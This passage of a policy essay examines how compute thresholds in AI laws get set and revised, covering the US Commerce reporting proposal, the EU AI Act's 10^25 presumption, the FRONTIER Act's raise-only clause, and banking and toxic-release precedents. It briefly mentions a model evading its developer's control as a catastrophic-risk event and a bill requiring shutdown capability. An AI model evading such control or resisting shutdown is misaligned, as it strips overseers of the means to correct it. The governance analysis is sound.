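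Commerce published the reporting proposal in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, more than ten months after President Biden's executive order called for reports, and gave the public 30 days to comment. The rule would have required companies to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions on the subjects listed in the order. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven straight quarters. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had similar duties.

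The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined, and thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, that comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is very little for a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

Commerce invited comments on the threshold but proposed the same 10^26 as the order. It acknowledged that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." It expected more companies to exceed the threshold over the next few years and said that later updates might limit the increase. Officials thus seem to have expected to raise the threshold, at least to keep the paperwork manageable.

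Commerce never finalized its proposed reporting rule. Comments closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before the change of president, and on his first day President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the rule. The Defense Production Act, which provides the power to require such reports, remains in force, so a later administration could propose a new rule.

The export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, got further. Commerce published it as an interim final rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Besides restricting exports of AI chips, it required a license to send the weights (trained parameters) of certain models to much of the world. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those with published weights and those less powerful than the best published model, so its coverage would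 have narrowed as published models improved. Companies headquartered in the United States and 18 allied countries had an easier route for many transfers.

Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

In principle, a final rule is harder to undo than a proposal, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal it. This gave the export rule little protection, because Commerce could promise not to enforce it and formally repeal it later. Even a statutory threshold gives limited protection if the act also lets the agency grant broad exemptions, as the ownership-reporting case shows.

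### Expertise, detail and speed

Supporters of rulemaking expect agencies to know more than legislators about a technical subject, but that expertise seems to help only if someone makes the agency apply it to the number. Commerce had information that Congress lacked because it had already surveyed AI companies, yet its proposal kept the order's number and did not explain why 10^26 was better than a higher or lower figure. FinCEN's system records which reports investigators open, but the agency had set no performance goals for currency reports that would have put those data to use.

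The argument about detail is stronger. Commerce's proposal specified how fast the connections within a computing cluster had to be, how to count a combined multiplication and addition, and how long a company had to correct an incomplete answer. Legislators rarely have time to settle such points, and an agency can correct a mistake in them without legislators having to amend the law.

How quickly an agency changes a number depends on what the administration wants. FinCEN's border orders, the exemption for US companies and the MTOPS increases all moved quickly, and none had to wait for a full round of public comment. The overdue currency review lacked the administration's support. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, but giving Treasury and the SEC the power to update the two financial figures would have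 made no difference, because they already had it.

The two figures are well-known failures, so they probably make agencies look worse than they are on average. No one seems to have counted how often agencies in general revise the thresholds they control. Congress has done no better with the currency report. It could have changed the $10,000 figure by statute at any time since 1972, but members introduced bills to do so only after decades of inflation.

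Whether an agency changes a threshold may depend mostly on who benefits from the old number. Computer manufacturers lost sales when the MTOPS level was too low, and they pressed successive presidents to raise it. Banks want a higher currency threshold, but many investigators value the reports they get under the current one. Companies that raise money privately have little reason to ask for higher accreditation thresholds, because they gain potential investors as more households qualify.

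AI developers would have an interest in raising a compute threshold as their paperwork grew. Fewer organizations would press an agency to lower it when better algorithms let dangerous models fall below it, and the developers of those models would object. An agency that responded mainly to pressure would therefore tend to raise the threshold or leave it alone, even when the risk was a reason to lower it.

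## The European Commission's power to amend its threshold

Treasury and the SEC were free to update their dollar figures but mostly left them unchanged. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary. The Act sets that threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US figure. The Commission does not appear to have changed the number by early December 2026, although France, Germany and a study for the Commission's own research service had all favored raising it.

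### What follows from crossing 10^25

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose AI models have "systemic risk." General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Systemic risk is a risk of widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society that is specific to the most capable models. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities," defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can establish this with benchmarks and other tests, but the act presumes it for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk by its own decision.

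A model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the provider must also evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

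A provider can contest the presumption by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The act treats this as an exception and puts the burden of proof on the provider. The US state laws have no similar exception, so a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model in California whatever it can do. The exception makes an outdated threshold less harmful in Europe, but Commission staff have to read each provider's arguments.

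### Changing the number by delegated act

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary," so that it reflects the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure with which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law. Here it would replace the figure in the AI Act itself, without the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers having to pass a new law.

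The article names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change. These usually support opposite changes, so the article allows the threshold to be lowered as well as raised. Its reference to the state of the art favors an increase, however, because the largest models use more compute every year.

Article 97 sets out the procedure, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates it. The Commission first consults experts, including those from national governments. After adopting a delegated act, it notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the new threshold can take effect sooner.

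| Step | EU delegated act | US agency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Review before adoption | Commission consults experts, including those from member states | White House reviews significant rules twice, for up to 90 days each time |
| Public comment | Four weeks for a recent draft under the AI Act | Commonly 30 to 60 days |
| Legislative check | Parliament or Council can block the act within three months, or six if extended | Congress can block the rule only by passing a law |
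| Removing the power | Parliament or Council can revoke it at any time | Congress has to pass a new act |
| Expiry of the power | After five years, unless renewed | Usually none |

The four-week figure comes from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* and concerns an implementing act, a related kind of measure that sets out details without amending the law. Four weeks of comment and three months for objections add up to about 120 days, or about 210 with the extension. In the US, two full White House reviews, a short comment period and the usual wait before a rule takes effect add up to 240 days. None of these totals includes research or drafting. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would become about 1.7 times as large in 120 days and 2.5 times as large in 210.

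The two systems differ most in their legislative check. After INS v. Chadha, neither the House nor the Senate can block a US agency's threshold alone, but the EU treaties let either Parliament or the Council block the Commission's. Blocking it isn't easy, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. If neither blocks it, the new threshold takes effect, as the President's new MTOPS levels did when Congress took no action.

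Revocation ends the Commission's power from the day after the decision is published, or from a later date if the decision gives one, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. If Parliament regretted allowing a new threshold, it could use revocation to stop the Commission from changing the threshold again, but restoring the old one would then require new legislation.

The current five-year term runs until August 1, 2029. The Commission has to report on its use of the power at least nine months before then, by about November 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends.

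### What the Commission has done

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (copy in PPC Land, 2025) repeated the 10^25 presumption. Later that month, Luca Bertuzzi of MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plan to update the threshold. He wrote that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The act already lets a provider contest the presumption, so these experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer way to do so.

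In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts to help put the rules for general-purpose models into practice. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

The Commission then put the threshold on its agenda for 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document listing what the Commission planned to adopt that year and what could wait. *AI View* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026), a law firm's summary of the press coverage, includes a delegated act on the threshold among the priorities, "tentatively scheduled for 2026." Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*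 (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves that summer. Regulation 2026/1744, adopted on July 8, simplified large parts of the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. But it amended nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 51, which sets the threshold, stayed the same. This is consistent with the Commission's preference, reported by Bertuzzi a year earlier, to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

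The Commission began enforcing the rules in August 2026 with the original threshold, and there has been little sign of a change since. Uuk's (2026) summary of what the Commission's AI Office told an advisory forum on November 16, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, doesn't mention a new threshold, though a short summary could easily omit one. If the Commission did adopt a delegated act in the last weeks of 2026, the act would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

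### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold can work well for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They think the 10^25 threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecast of how many models would exceed it between August 2025 and August 2026 was extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007.

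Their second argument is that evaluations take skilled staff, so a regulator with too many models to evaluate will do each one badly. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model that Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 by mid-2025. Hiring more staff would also solve this problem. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources," but the same sentence leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

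France and Germany's concern about local firms has become more pressing as computing has become cheaper. By Clark's 2024 figures, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If chips have improved by 49 percent a year since, it would now cost about $3 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford. The cost of complying with the resulting duties could then be a significant share of what such a company spends on the model.

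A threshold of 10^26 would also match the US state laws, but it would not stay current for long. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in the threshold covers about 17 months of growth. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown 125-fold in the three years since, and a threshold raised in proportion would now be 1.25 × 10^27.

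Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also suggest that officials publish projected ranges so that companies can plan training runs, which typically last two to six months. That schedule would be awkward under Article 97 because, if the objection period were extended, one change could still be before Parliament and the Council when the next review began. The Commission would have to set each threshold for the models it expected half a year or more ahead, much as US officials set MTOPS levels for computers that did not exist yet.

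### Reasons to keep 10^25

The best argument against an increase is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, while the Joint Research Centre was preparing the study for publication. Erben and colleagues write that compute-based regulation would become entirely invalid if companies could keep improving their existing models with post-training that uses little compute, and so stopped needing more. They saw "no signs of this occurring," but the centre's expert group had worked from September 2024 to June 2025, before GPT-5's release. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model, and better post-training had reduced the compute needed to make it. If it used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Epoch AI's figures suggest it may have, the recommended threshold would not have covered it.

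Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, so compute may still matter, but raising the threshold tenfold would have been risky at the time. The Commission could have designated GPT-5 individually, but it would have had to notice the problem and make a case for each such model.

Better algorithms are another reason not to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that such improvements could even justify lowering it, but they would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many older models. They also concede that 10^25 FLOP may be reasonable if the law is meant to cover more than the few most advanced models.

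CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is a sufficient criterion for risk, or even a necessary one. If that doubt is justified, changing the compute threshold would accomplish little, and the Commission should be developing other tests. But Simmons & Simmons lists the qualitative criteria for systemic risk among the measures the Commission had put off.

Bertuzzi presents the dispute partly as one between adaptability and legal predictability. Predictability is a good reason not to lower the threshold suddenly, because a company could become covered halfway through a training run, but it matters much less for an increase, which mostly releases companies from duties. There is a better case for waiting a few months before picking a new number. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, and it should learn from providers' notifications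 how many models are above the threshold, which outsiders can only estimate.

### "Shall," but "when necessary"

In practice, Article 51(3) is close to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which the US Secretary of Energy "may" propose a new definition, although the article's wording is stronger. The Commission must act when a change is necessary, but the article sets no deadline for deciding whether one is, and no limit on how outdated the threshold may become first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures if the law does not specify timing.

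One can reasonably argue that a change is already overdue. The presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and the largest known training run of mid-2025 used about 50 times the threshold. But the Commission can reply that models trained with 10^25 FLOP have become more capable and that the threshold still covers the right risks. Both readings are defensible because the article mentions algorithms as well as hardware, and a court would probably hesitate to choose between them.

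Parliament and the Council have given the Commission firmer duties than the one in Article 51. Regulation 2026/1744 requires it to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product-safety rules by August 2, 2027. A deadline makes a failure to act easy to prove. In 2012, Parliament and the Council gave the Commission until December 13, 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in products such as disinfectants and pesticides. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. A government suing over Article 51 would first have to prove that a new threshold was necessary.

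A legal deadline doesn't guarantee that the Commission will act on time. It didn't adopt the chemical criteria until 2017, and in February 2026 it missed the AI Act's deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. But the deadline made the delay obvious, and the Commission soon announced a new timetable. The compute threshold has no such deadline, so the Commission can delay a tentative plan for 2026 without breaching a legal obligation.

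## Limits on an agency's power to move the number

Congress can't give one of its chambers the kind of veto that Parliament and the Council have over the Commission's threshold. To restrain an agency that can change a threshold, it has to write most of the limits into the act.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a power without such limits in its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency for advanced AI, sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised, and let the agency revise the technical criteria for sorting them. The agency could have raised or lowered a compute threshold by any amount it could defend in court. This would have let it adjust the threshold as risks changed, but it could also have abused the power in either direction.

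A bounded delegation gives up some of that flexibility to rule out the changes that legislators fear most.

### What an act can limit

| Limit | Example for a threshold of 10^26 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The agency may only raise the number | It can't correct a number that is too high |
| Floor and ceiling | The number must stay between 10^25 and 10^28 | The limits go out of date too |
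| Size of step | No change may exceed a factor of ten | The number may fall behind |
| Required findings | The agency must show that the models it releases from the law pose little risk | Officials can assert this without measuring it |
| Review dates | The agency must decide every two years whether to act | It can decide to do nothing |
| Delay before effect | A change applies after 180 days | The new number is already old when it starts |
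| Default | 10^26 stands until the agency acts | Inaction costs the agency nothing |

Numerical limits on these changes are hard to set because training compute and algorithmic efficiency can grow so much in a few years. Suppose an act lets an agency change the threshold by at most a factor of ten every two years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs grow 25-fold over two years, so a threshold meant to stay just above them falls behind by a further factor of 2.5 at each change. The same cap would let the agency lower the threshold enough to match efficiency gains of threefold a year, or ninefold over two years, but not gains of tenfold a year.

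Legislators can set a useful floor and ceiling for the threshold only after they decide what the threshold is for, which is the policy question they were most worried about leaving to the agency. After three years, a threshold that follows the largest models could be more than 3,000 times as high as one that follows a fixed capability, and limits wide enough to allow both would hardly restrain the agency.

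Procedural limits last longer because they don't depend on a forecast, but they leave more to the good faith of officials. The President's reports on MTOPS levels often omitted subjects they were required to cover, yet every increase took effect.

In most threshold laws, the old number stays in force if the agency does nothing. Congress has sometimes set a stricter default. In 1984 it banned land disposal of many untreated hazardous wastes from fixed dates, unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued treatment standards by then. EPA signed the last group of standards on the day of the final deadline, May 8, 1990. An AI law could work similarly if, for example, the threshold fell to 10^25 whenever the agency missed a review. Developers would then have a strong interest in the agency finishing its review.

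### The FRONTIER Act's threshold clause

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed threshold clause in a federal AI bill of 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with four cosponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees the same day. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill is the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier.

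The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" that figure and the revenue and spending amounts that identify larger developers. The clause does not authorize decreases, but it places no other restriction on the number itself, such as a ceiling or a limit on the size of an increase.

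The clause then gives the Under Secretary a standard to apply. Each threshold must be at the level "best calculated to ensure" that the law covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out those whose activities do not. The Under Secretary has to take into account:

- advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency
- changes in the cost of developing and training foundation models
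- inflation
- the expected effect on the companies concerned

This standard is much more specific than the EU's reference to the state of the art because it ties the threshold to risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An Under Secretary who raised the threshold only because too many companies were filing reports would not be following that standard.

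The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision and its basis on the Commerce Department's website. This duty is firmer than the Commission's, because an official who misses the deadline has plainly broken the law. Publication also lets critics challenge the reasoning. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to send the review to Congress, or to consider whether the threshold has become too high.

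An increase in the threshold can take effect no earlier than 180 days after the Under Secretary publishes the final rule, and it applies only to obligations that arise from then on. A developer would still have to report anything that happened before. The usual wait is 30 days, so a rulemaking that would normally take 240 days would take 390. The largest training runs would grow about 5.6-fold in that time.

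Six months is an odd delay for a change that can only reduce the number of companies covered, because companies need warning before they take on a new duty, but few would object to losing one early. The delay would, however, give Congress and the courts time to respond if an Under Secretary wanted to exempt AI developers. Treasury's interim final rule, by contrast, freed US companies from ownership reporting immediately. The Commerce Department could still announce that it would not enforce the law during the six months, as it did with its AI export rule.

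The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow." That is a fair description of the direction in which the Under Secretary can move the threshold, but less so of how far. An increase from 10^26 to 10^29 would be lawful if the Under Secretary could defend 10^29 as the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

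The bill also leaves unclear who would do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary's position exists only in a definition. The earlier discussion draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, but the FRONTIER Act dropped both. Comparing algorithmic efficiency with risk every two years requires people who understand AI training. An office without them would probably keep the existing number or accept the industry's figures.

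The clause also contains small drafting errors. It refers to subsections (l), (o) and (v) of the definitions, which the bill numbers as paragraphs (12), (15) and (22). Each letter's position in the alphabet matches the paragraph number, so a court would almost certainly see what Congress meant. A company with a lot of money at stake might still base an argument on the mismatch, and renumbering would prevent that.

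### A standard that points both ways

The Under Secretary has to look for the threshold that best separates risky models from safe ones, but can only raise the existing threshold. Suppose better training methods let developers build a catastrophically dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Meeting the standard would then require a threshold at or below that level, but the Under Secretary could not lower it from 10^26, so it would miss the model.

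Algorithmic efficiency, the first factor listed, is mainly a reason to lower the threshold, but under section 3(f) it can only weigh against an increase. This still constrains the Under Secretary, who may want to raise the threshold because chips have become cheaper but must also consider that models just below the new threshold have become more capable. The threshold can therefore adapt to only some technical progress, although the clause gives the impression that it adapts to technical progress in general.

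The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks from a "frontier model," which means a model above the threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, so it can't present catastrophic risk under the bill, however dangerous it is. This does little harm while the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, because that never requires assessing models below it. If Congress changed "increase" to "change" to allow decreases, it would also have to rewrite the definition, because otherwise the risks from models below the threshold could never justify lowering it.

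It is also unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. The better reading is probably that the Under Secretary can raise or lower the threshold freely as long as it doesn't fall below 10^26. On that reading, if the threshold rose to 10^27 and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations then turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^26. The power is to increase the figure specified in the definitions, which is 10^26, and 3 × 10^26 is still higher than that. An agency can also normally repeal its own rules, and repeal would restore the original figure. But the power to "increase" could also be read as allowing only upward changes, so that only Congress could lower the threshold. One sentence in the bill could settle the point, which matters because an official who couldn't reverse an increase would have a good reason not to make one.

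### Whether an agency should be able to lower the number

The argument for allowing decreases is that developers keep reaching the same capabilities with less compute, as *The Closing Window* argues. If the agency can only raise the threshold, each increase widens the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for a given capability. If the Under Secretary raised the figure to 10^27 to keep up with larger training runs, and efficiency improved threefold a year, then after three years a developer could match one of today's 10^26 models with about 1/270 of the compute set by the new threshold.

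Congress could lower the number itself, but it would have to notice the problem and pass an act. The most likely reason to lower it, such as alarming test results from a fairly small model, would also be urgent, and an agency could respond within months.

When the duties are light, a threshold that is too low can do less harm than one that is too high. Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal implied about 333 hours of work a year for each company. If the agency sets the threshold too low, some companies do that much unnecessary work. If it can't lower a threshold that is too high, the government may not learn of a dangerous model until someone misuses it.

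The argument for letting an agency raise the threshold but not lower it is mainly about consent. When members of Congress vote for a law with a threshold of 10^26, they and the companies they represent know roughly whom it covers. An agency that can only raise the number can't bring more companies under the law, although companies can still come under it by training larger models. SB 1047's cost floor gave small developers the same kind of assurance. This protection matters more in the FRONTIER Act than in a pure reporting law because, according to the bill's summary, the Act provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders suspending a frontier developer's work on a model. If an official could lower the threshold, they could extend those powers to new companies without a vote.

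A raise-only clause is also easier to pass. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the objection on November 30, putting the leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Someone with this worry would not accept a law that started at 10^26 but let an agency lower the threshold to 10^25 the next year.

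A law with a low compute threshold can still be weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the same draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although the draft's threshold was a tenth as high. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The dispute over the bill's strength was largely separate from the dispute over its compute threshold.

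Sacks's objection points to a way to make a raise-only power work better. Congress should start with a low threshold, because the agency can correct a number that is too low but not one that is too high. A law that started at 10^25 would cover the efficient models that worry the critics, and the agency could exempt ordinary startups by raising the threshold as training runs grew. The FRONTIER Act combines a raise-only power with the higher of the two common figures, which increases the risk of starting too high. However, starting low depends on the agency using its power. Treasury left its $10,000 figure unchanged for half a century, and similar inaction at 10^25 would produce the outcome Sacks fears.

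Legislators could instead set different conditions for raising and lowering the threshold. An increase might require only a finding that the models it would exempt pose little risk. A decrease might require test results showing that models below the current threshold are dangerous, as well as longer notice to companies, and it might be barred from going below 10^25. Newly covered companies could have only reporting duties until Congress voted to apply the rest. This would protect small developers from the heaviest consequences of an agency decision while still letting the government learn about their models.

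Courts are likely to review decreases in the threshold more closely than increases, which is a reason to require stricter written findings for increases. A company that a decrease brings under the law can sue, and probably will. An increase benefits companies, and the people who lose are those who would have used the information. The Supreme Court held in FEC v. Akins (1998) that voters could sue over information that a law entitled them to see. A research group might therefore be able to challenge an increase that ended a developer's public reports, but it would have a harder time if the reports had gone only to the government.

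The July bill made a large increase in the threshold riskier because it restricted the states. Its summary describes a ban on new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, and lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. If the Under Secretary had raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 could have had no reporting duty under federal or state law.

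### The later federal bills

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced another, the MONITOR Act, the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It covers what developers would have to do, but doesn't include each bill's definition of a covered model or identify the official who could change it. It is therefore unclear whether the raise-only clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act remains in the revised one.

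The duties still suggest how much would depend on the threshold. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so whoever set the threshold would decide which companies need a license. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so an agency's power to lower the threshold is easiest to defend under that bill. Under the other two, Congress would have more reason to require strict findings from the agency before it lowers the threshold.

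In a November press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes." She could mean an adjustable threshold, or only safety standards that officials can update. The bill will need some way to adjust any compute figure it contains, because Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would start after 18 months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 11 times their present size by then, and a figure chosen to fit the models of December 2026 would be out of date before most of the law applied.

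None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the states' 10^26 thresholds would still cover models that a federal agency had stopped covering. This removes the worst consequence of a one-way federal power. A company would gain less from persuading the agency to raise the federal threshold, and the agency would have less to lose by waiting.

Members of Congress also proposed narrower laws in 2026 that depend less obviously on a number. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make certain developers report to the Secretary of Commerce, and its main section opens with the designation of covered models. In July, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu's office describes in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep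 the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then, and sponsors who reintroduce them could change their definitions.

### The $50 billion line for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, let the Federal Reserve raise a statutory threshold but not lower it. Section 165 required the Fed to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Fed could set a higher threshold for some of those standards, including banks' plans for their own orderly failure, limits on lending to a single company and extra public disclosures. To do so, it needed a recommendation from the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary.

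The Fed could not move the $50 billion threshold for the rules that mattered most to banks. These included requirements to hold capital to absorb losses, keep enough liquid assets to pay out withdrawals, and undergo annual stress tests. The Fed could adjust how strict these rules were, but it had to apply them to every bank above the threshold.

The Fed does not appear to have used its power to raise the threshold, even though some of its leaders thought $50 billion was too low. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of regulation, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion would be better. He asked Congress to make the change because the Fed could raise the threshold only for failure plans and disclosures, not for the core requirements. An agency may have little interest in using a power that covers only secondary requirements. The need for another body's recommendation probably discouraged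 the Fed further.

Congress took eight years to change the threshold itself, raising it from $50 billion to $250 billion in May 2018. During that time, few enough banks were above the old threshold that the Fed could supervise all of them. At the current growth rate, AI training runs would become almost 400,000 times as large in eight years.

The 2018 act also reversed the direction of the agency's power. Congress set the threshold for the stricter standards at $250 billion in assets, but the Fed can apply them to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it finds this appropriate to protect financial stability or the bank's own soundness. It has to consider the bank's size, complexity, riskiness and similar factors. The Fed can't apply the standards to banks below $100 billion, so those banks know they are exempt.

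This arrangement was tested in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank had held about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. The Fed had the power to apply the full standards to a bank of that size, but in 2019 it had adopted lighter standards for most banks in the range. Its April 2023 review blamed the bank's managers first but also found that the lower standards had made supervision less effective. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, which lost its depositors within two days. But the case shows that a power to apply rules below a threshold works only if officials are inclined to use it before something goes wrong.

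An AI law could copy this structure fairly directly. It might apply all its duties above 10^27 operations and let the agency extend some of them to models between 10^25 and 10^27 on a finding of risk. The lower limit would answer the objection that an agency might regulate every developer, and the agency could still cover efficient models that it could not reach if it were only allowed to raise the threshold. However, the agency would need information to make its finding, and developers below a compute threshold send it nothing, whereas banks send their regulators detailed accounts even when they are below the line.

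### Thresholds for toxic releases

Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 is probably the closest match in purpose to an AI reporting law. Congress passed the act two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories and certain other facilities must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The duty applies to a facility that makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

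EPA may raise or lower the threshold for any chemical, but the revised threshold must still result in reporting on "a substantial majority of total releases of the chemical" at the facilities covered by the law. It can also set separate thresholds for classes of chemicals or categories of facilities.

Lowering a threshold always meets this test, because more facilities report and the share of releases on record can only grow. The test therefore restricts EPA only when it raises a threshold, which is the opposite of the FRONTIER Act. Restricting increases suits a law whose main purpose is to inform people, because an agency would harm such a law most by cutting off the information.

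In 1999, EPA used this freedom to lower the thresholds for chemicals such as mercury and PCBs, which break down slowly and build up in animals and people, so that even small releases can do lasting harm. The new thresholds were 100 pounds, or 10 pounds for the most persistent chemicals. The same rule added dioxins to the list with a threshold of 0.1 grams, because facilities produce them only as by-products and would never come near 25,000 pounds. A limit on the size of each change, such as a factor of ten, would have prevented all of these.

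EPA made the reductions 13 years after the act, so having the power did not make it move quickly. But it did lower the reporting thresholds, against the wishes of the companies that had to report, because it had evidence that small amounts were dangerous. Resistance from developers alone therefore does not rule out a similar change for AI.

Separate thresholds for separate classes of model would be useful in an AI law too. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. The Under Secretary could not set a similar threshold under section 3(f), which provides for only one compute threshold and allows only increases to it.

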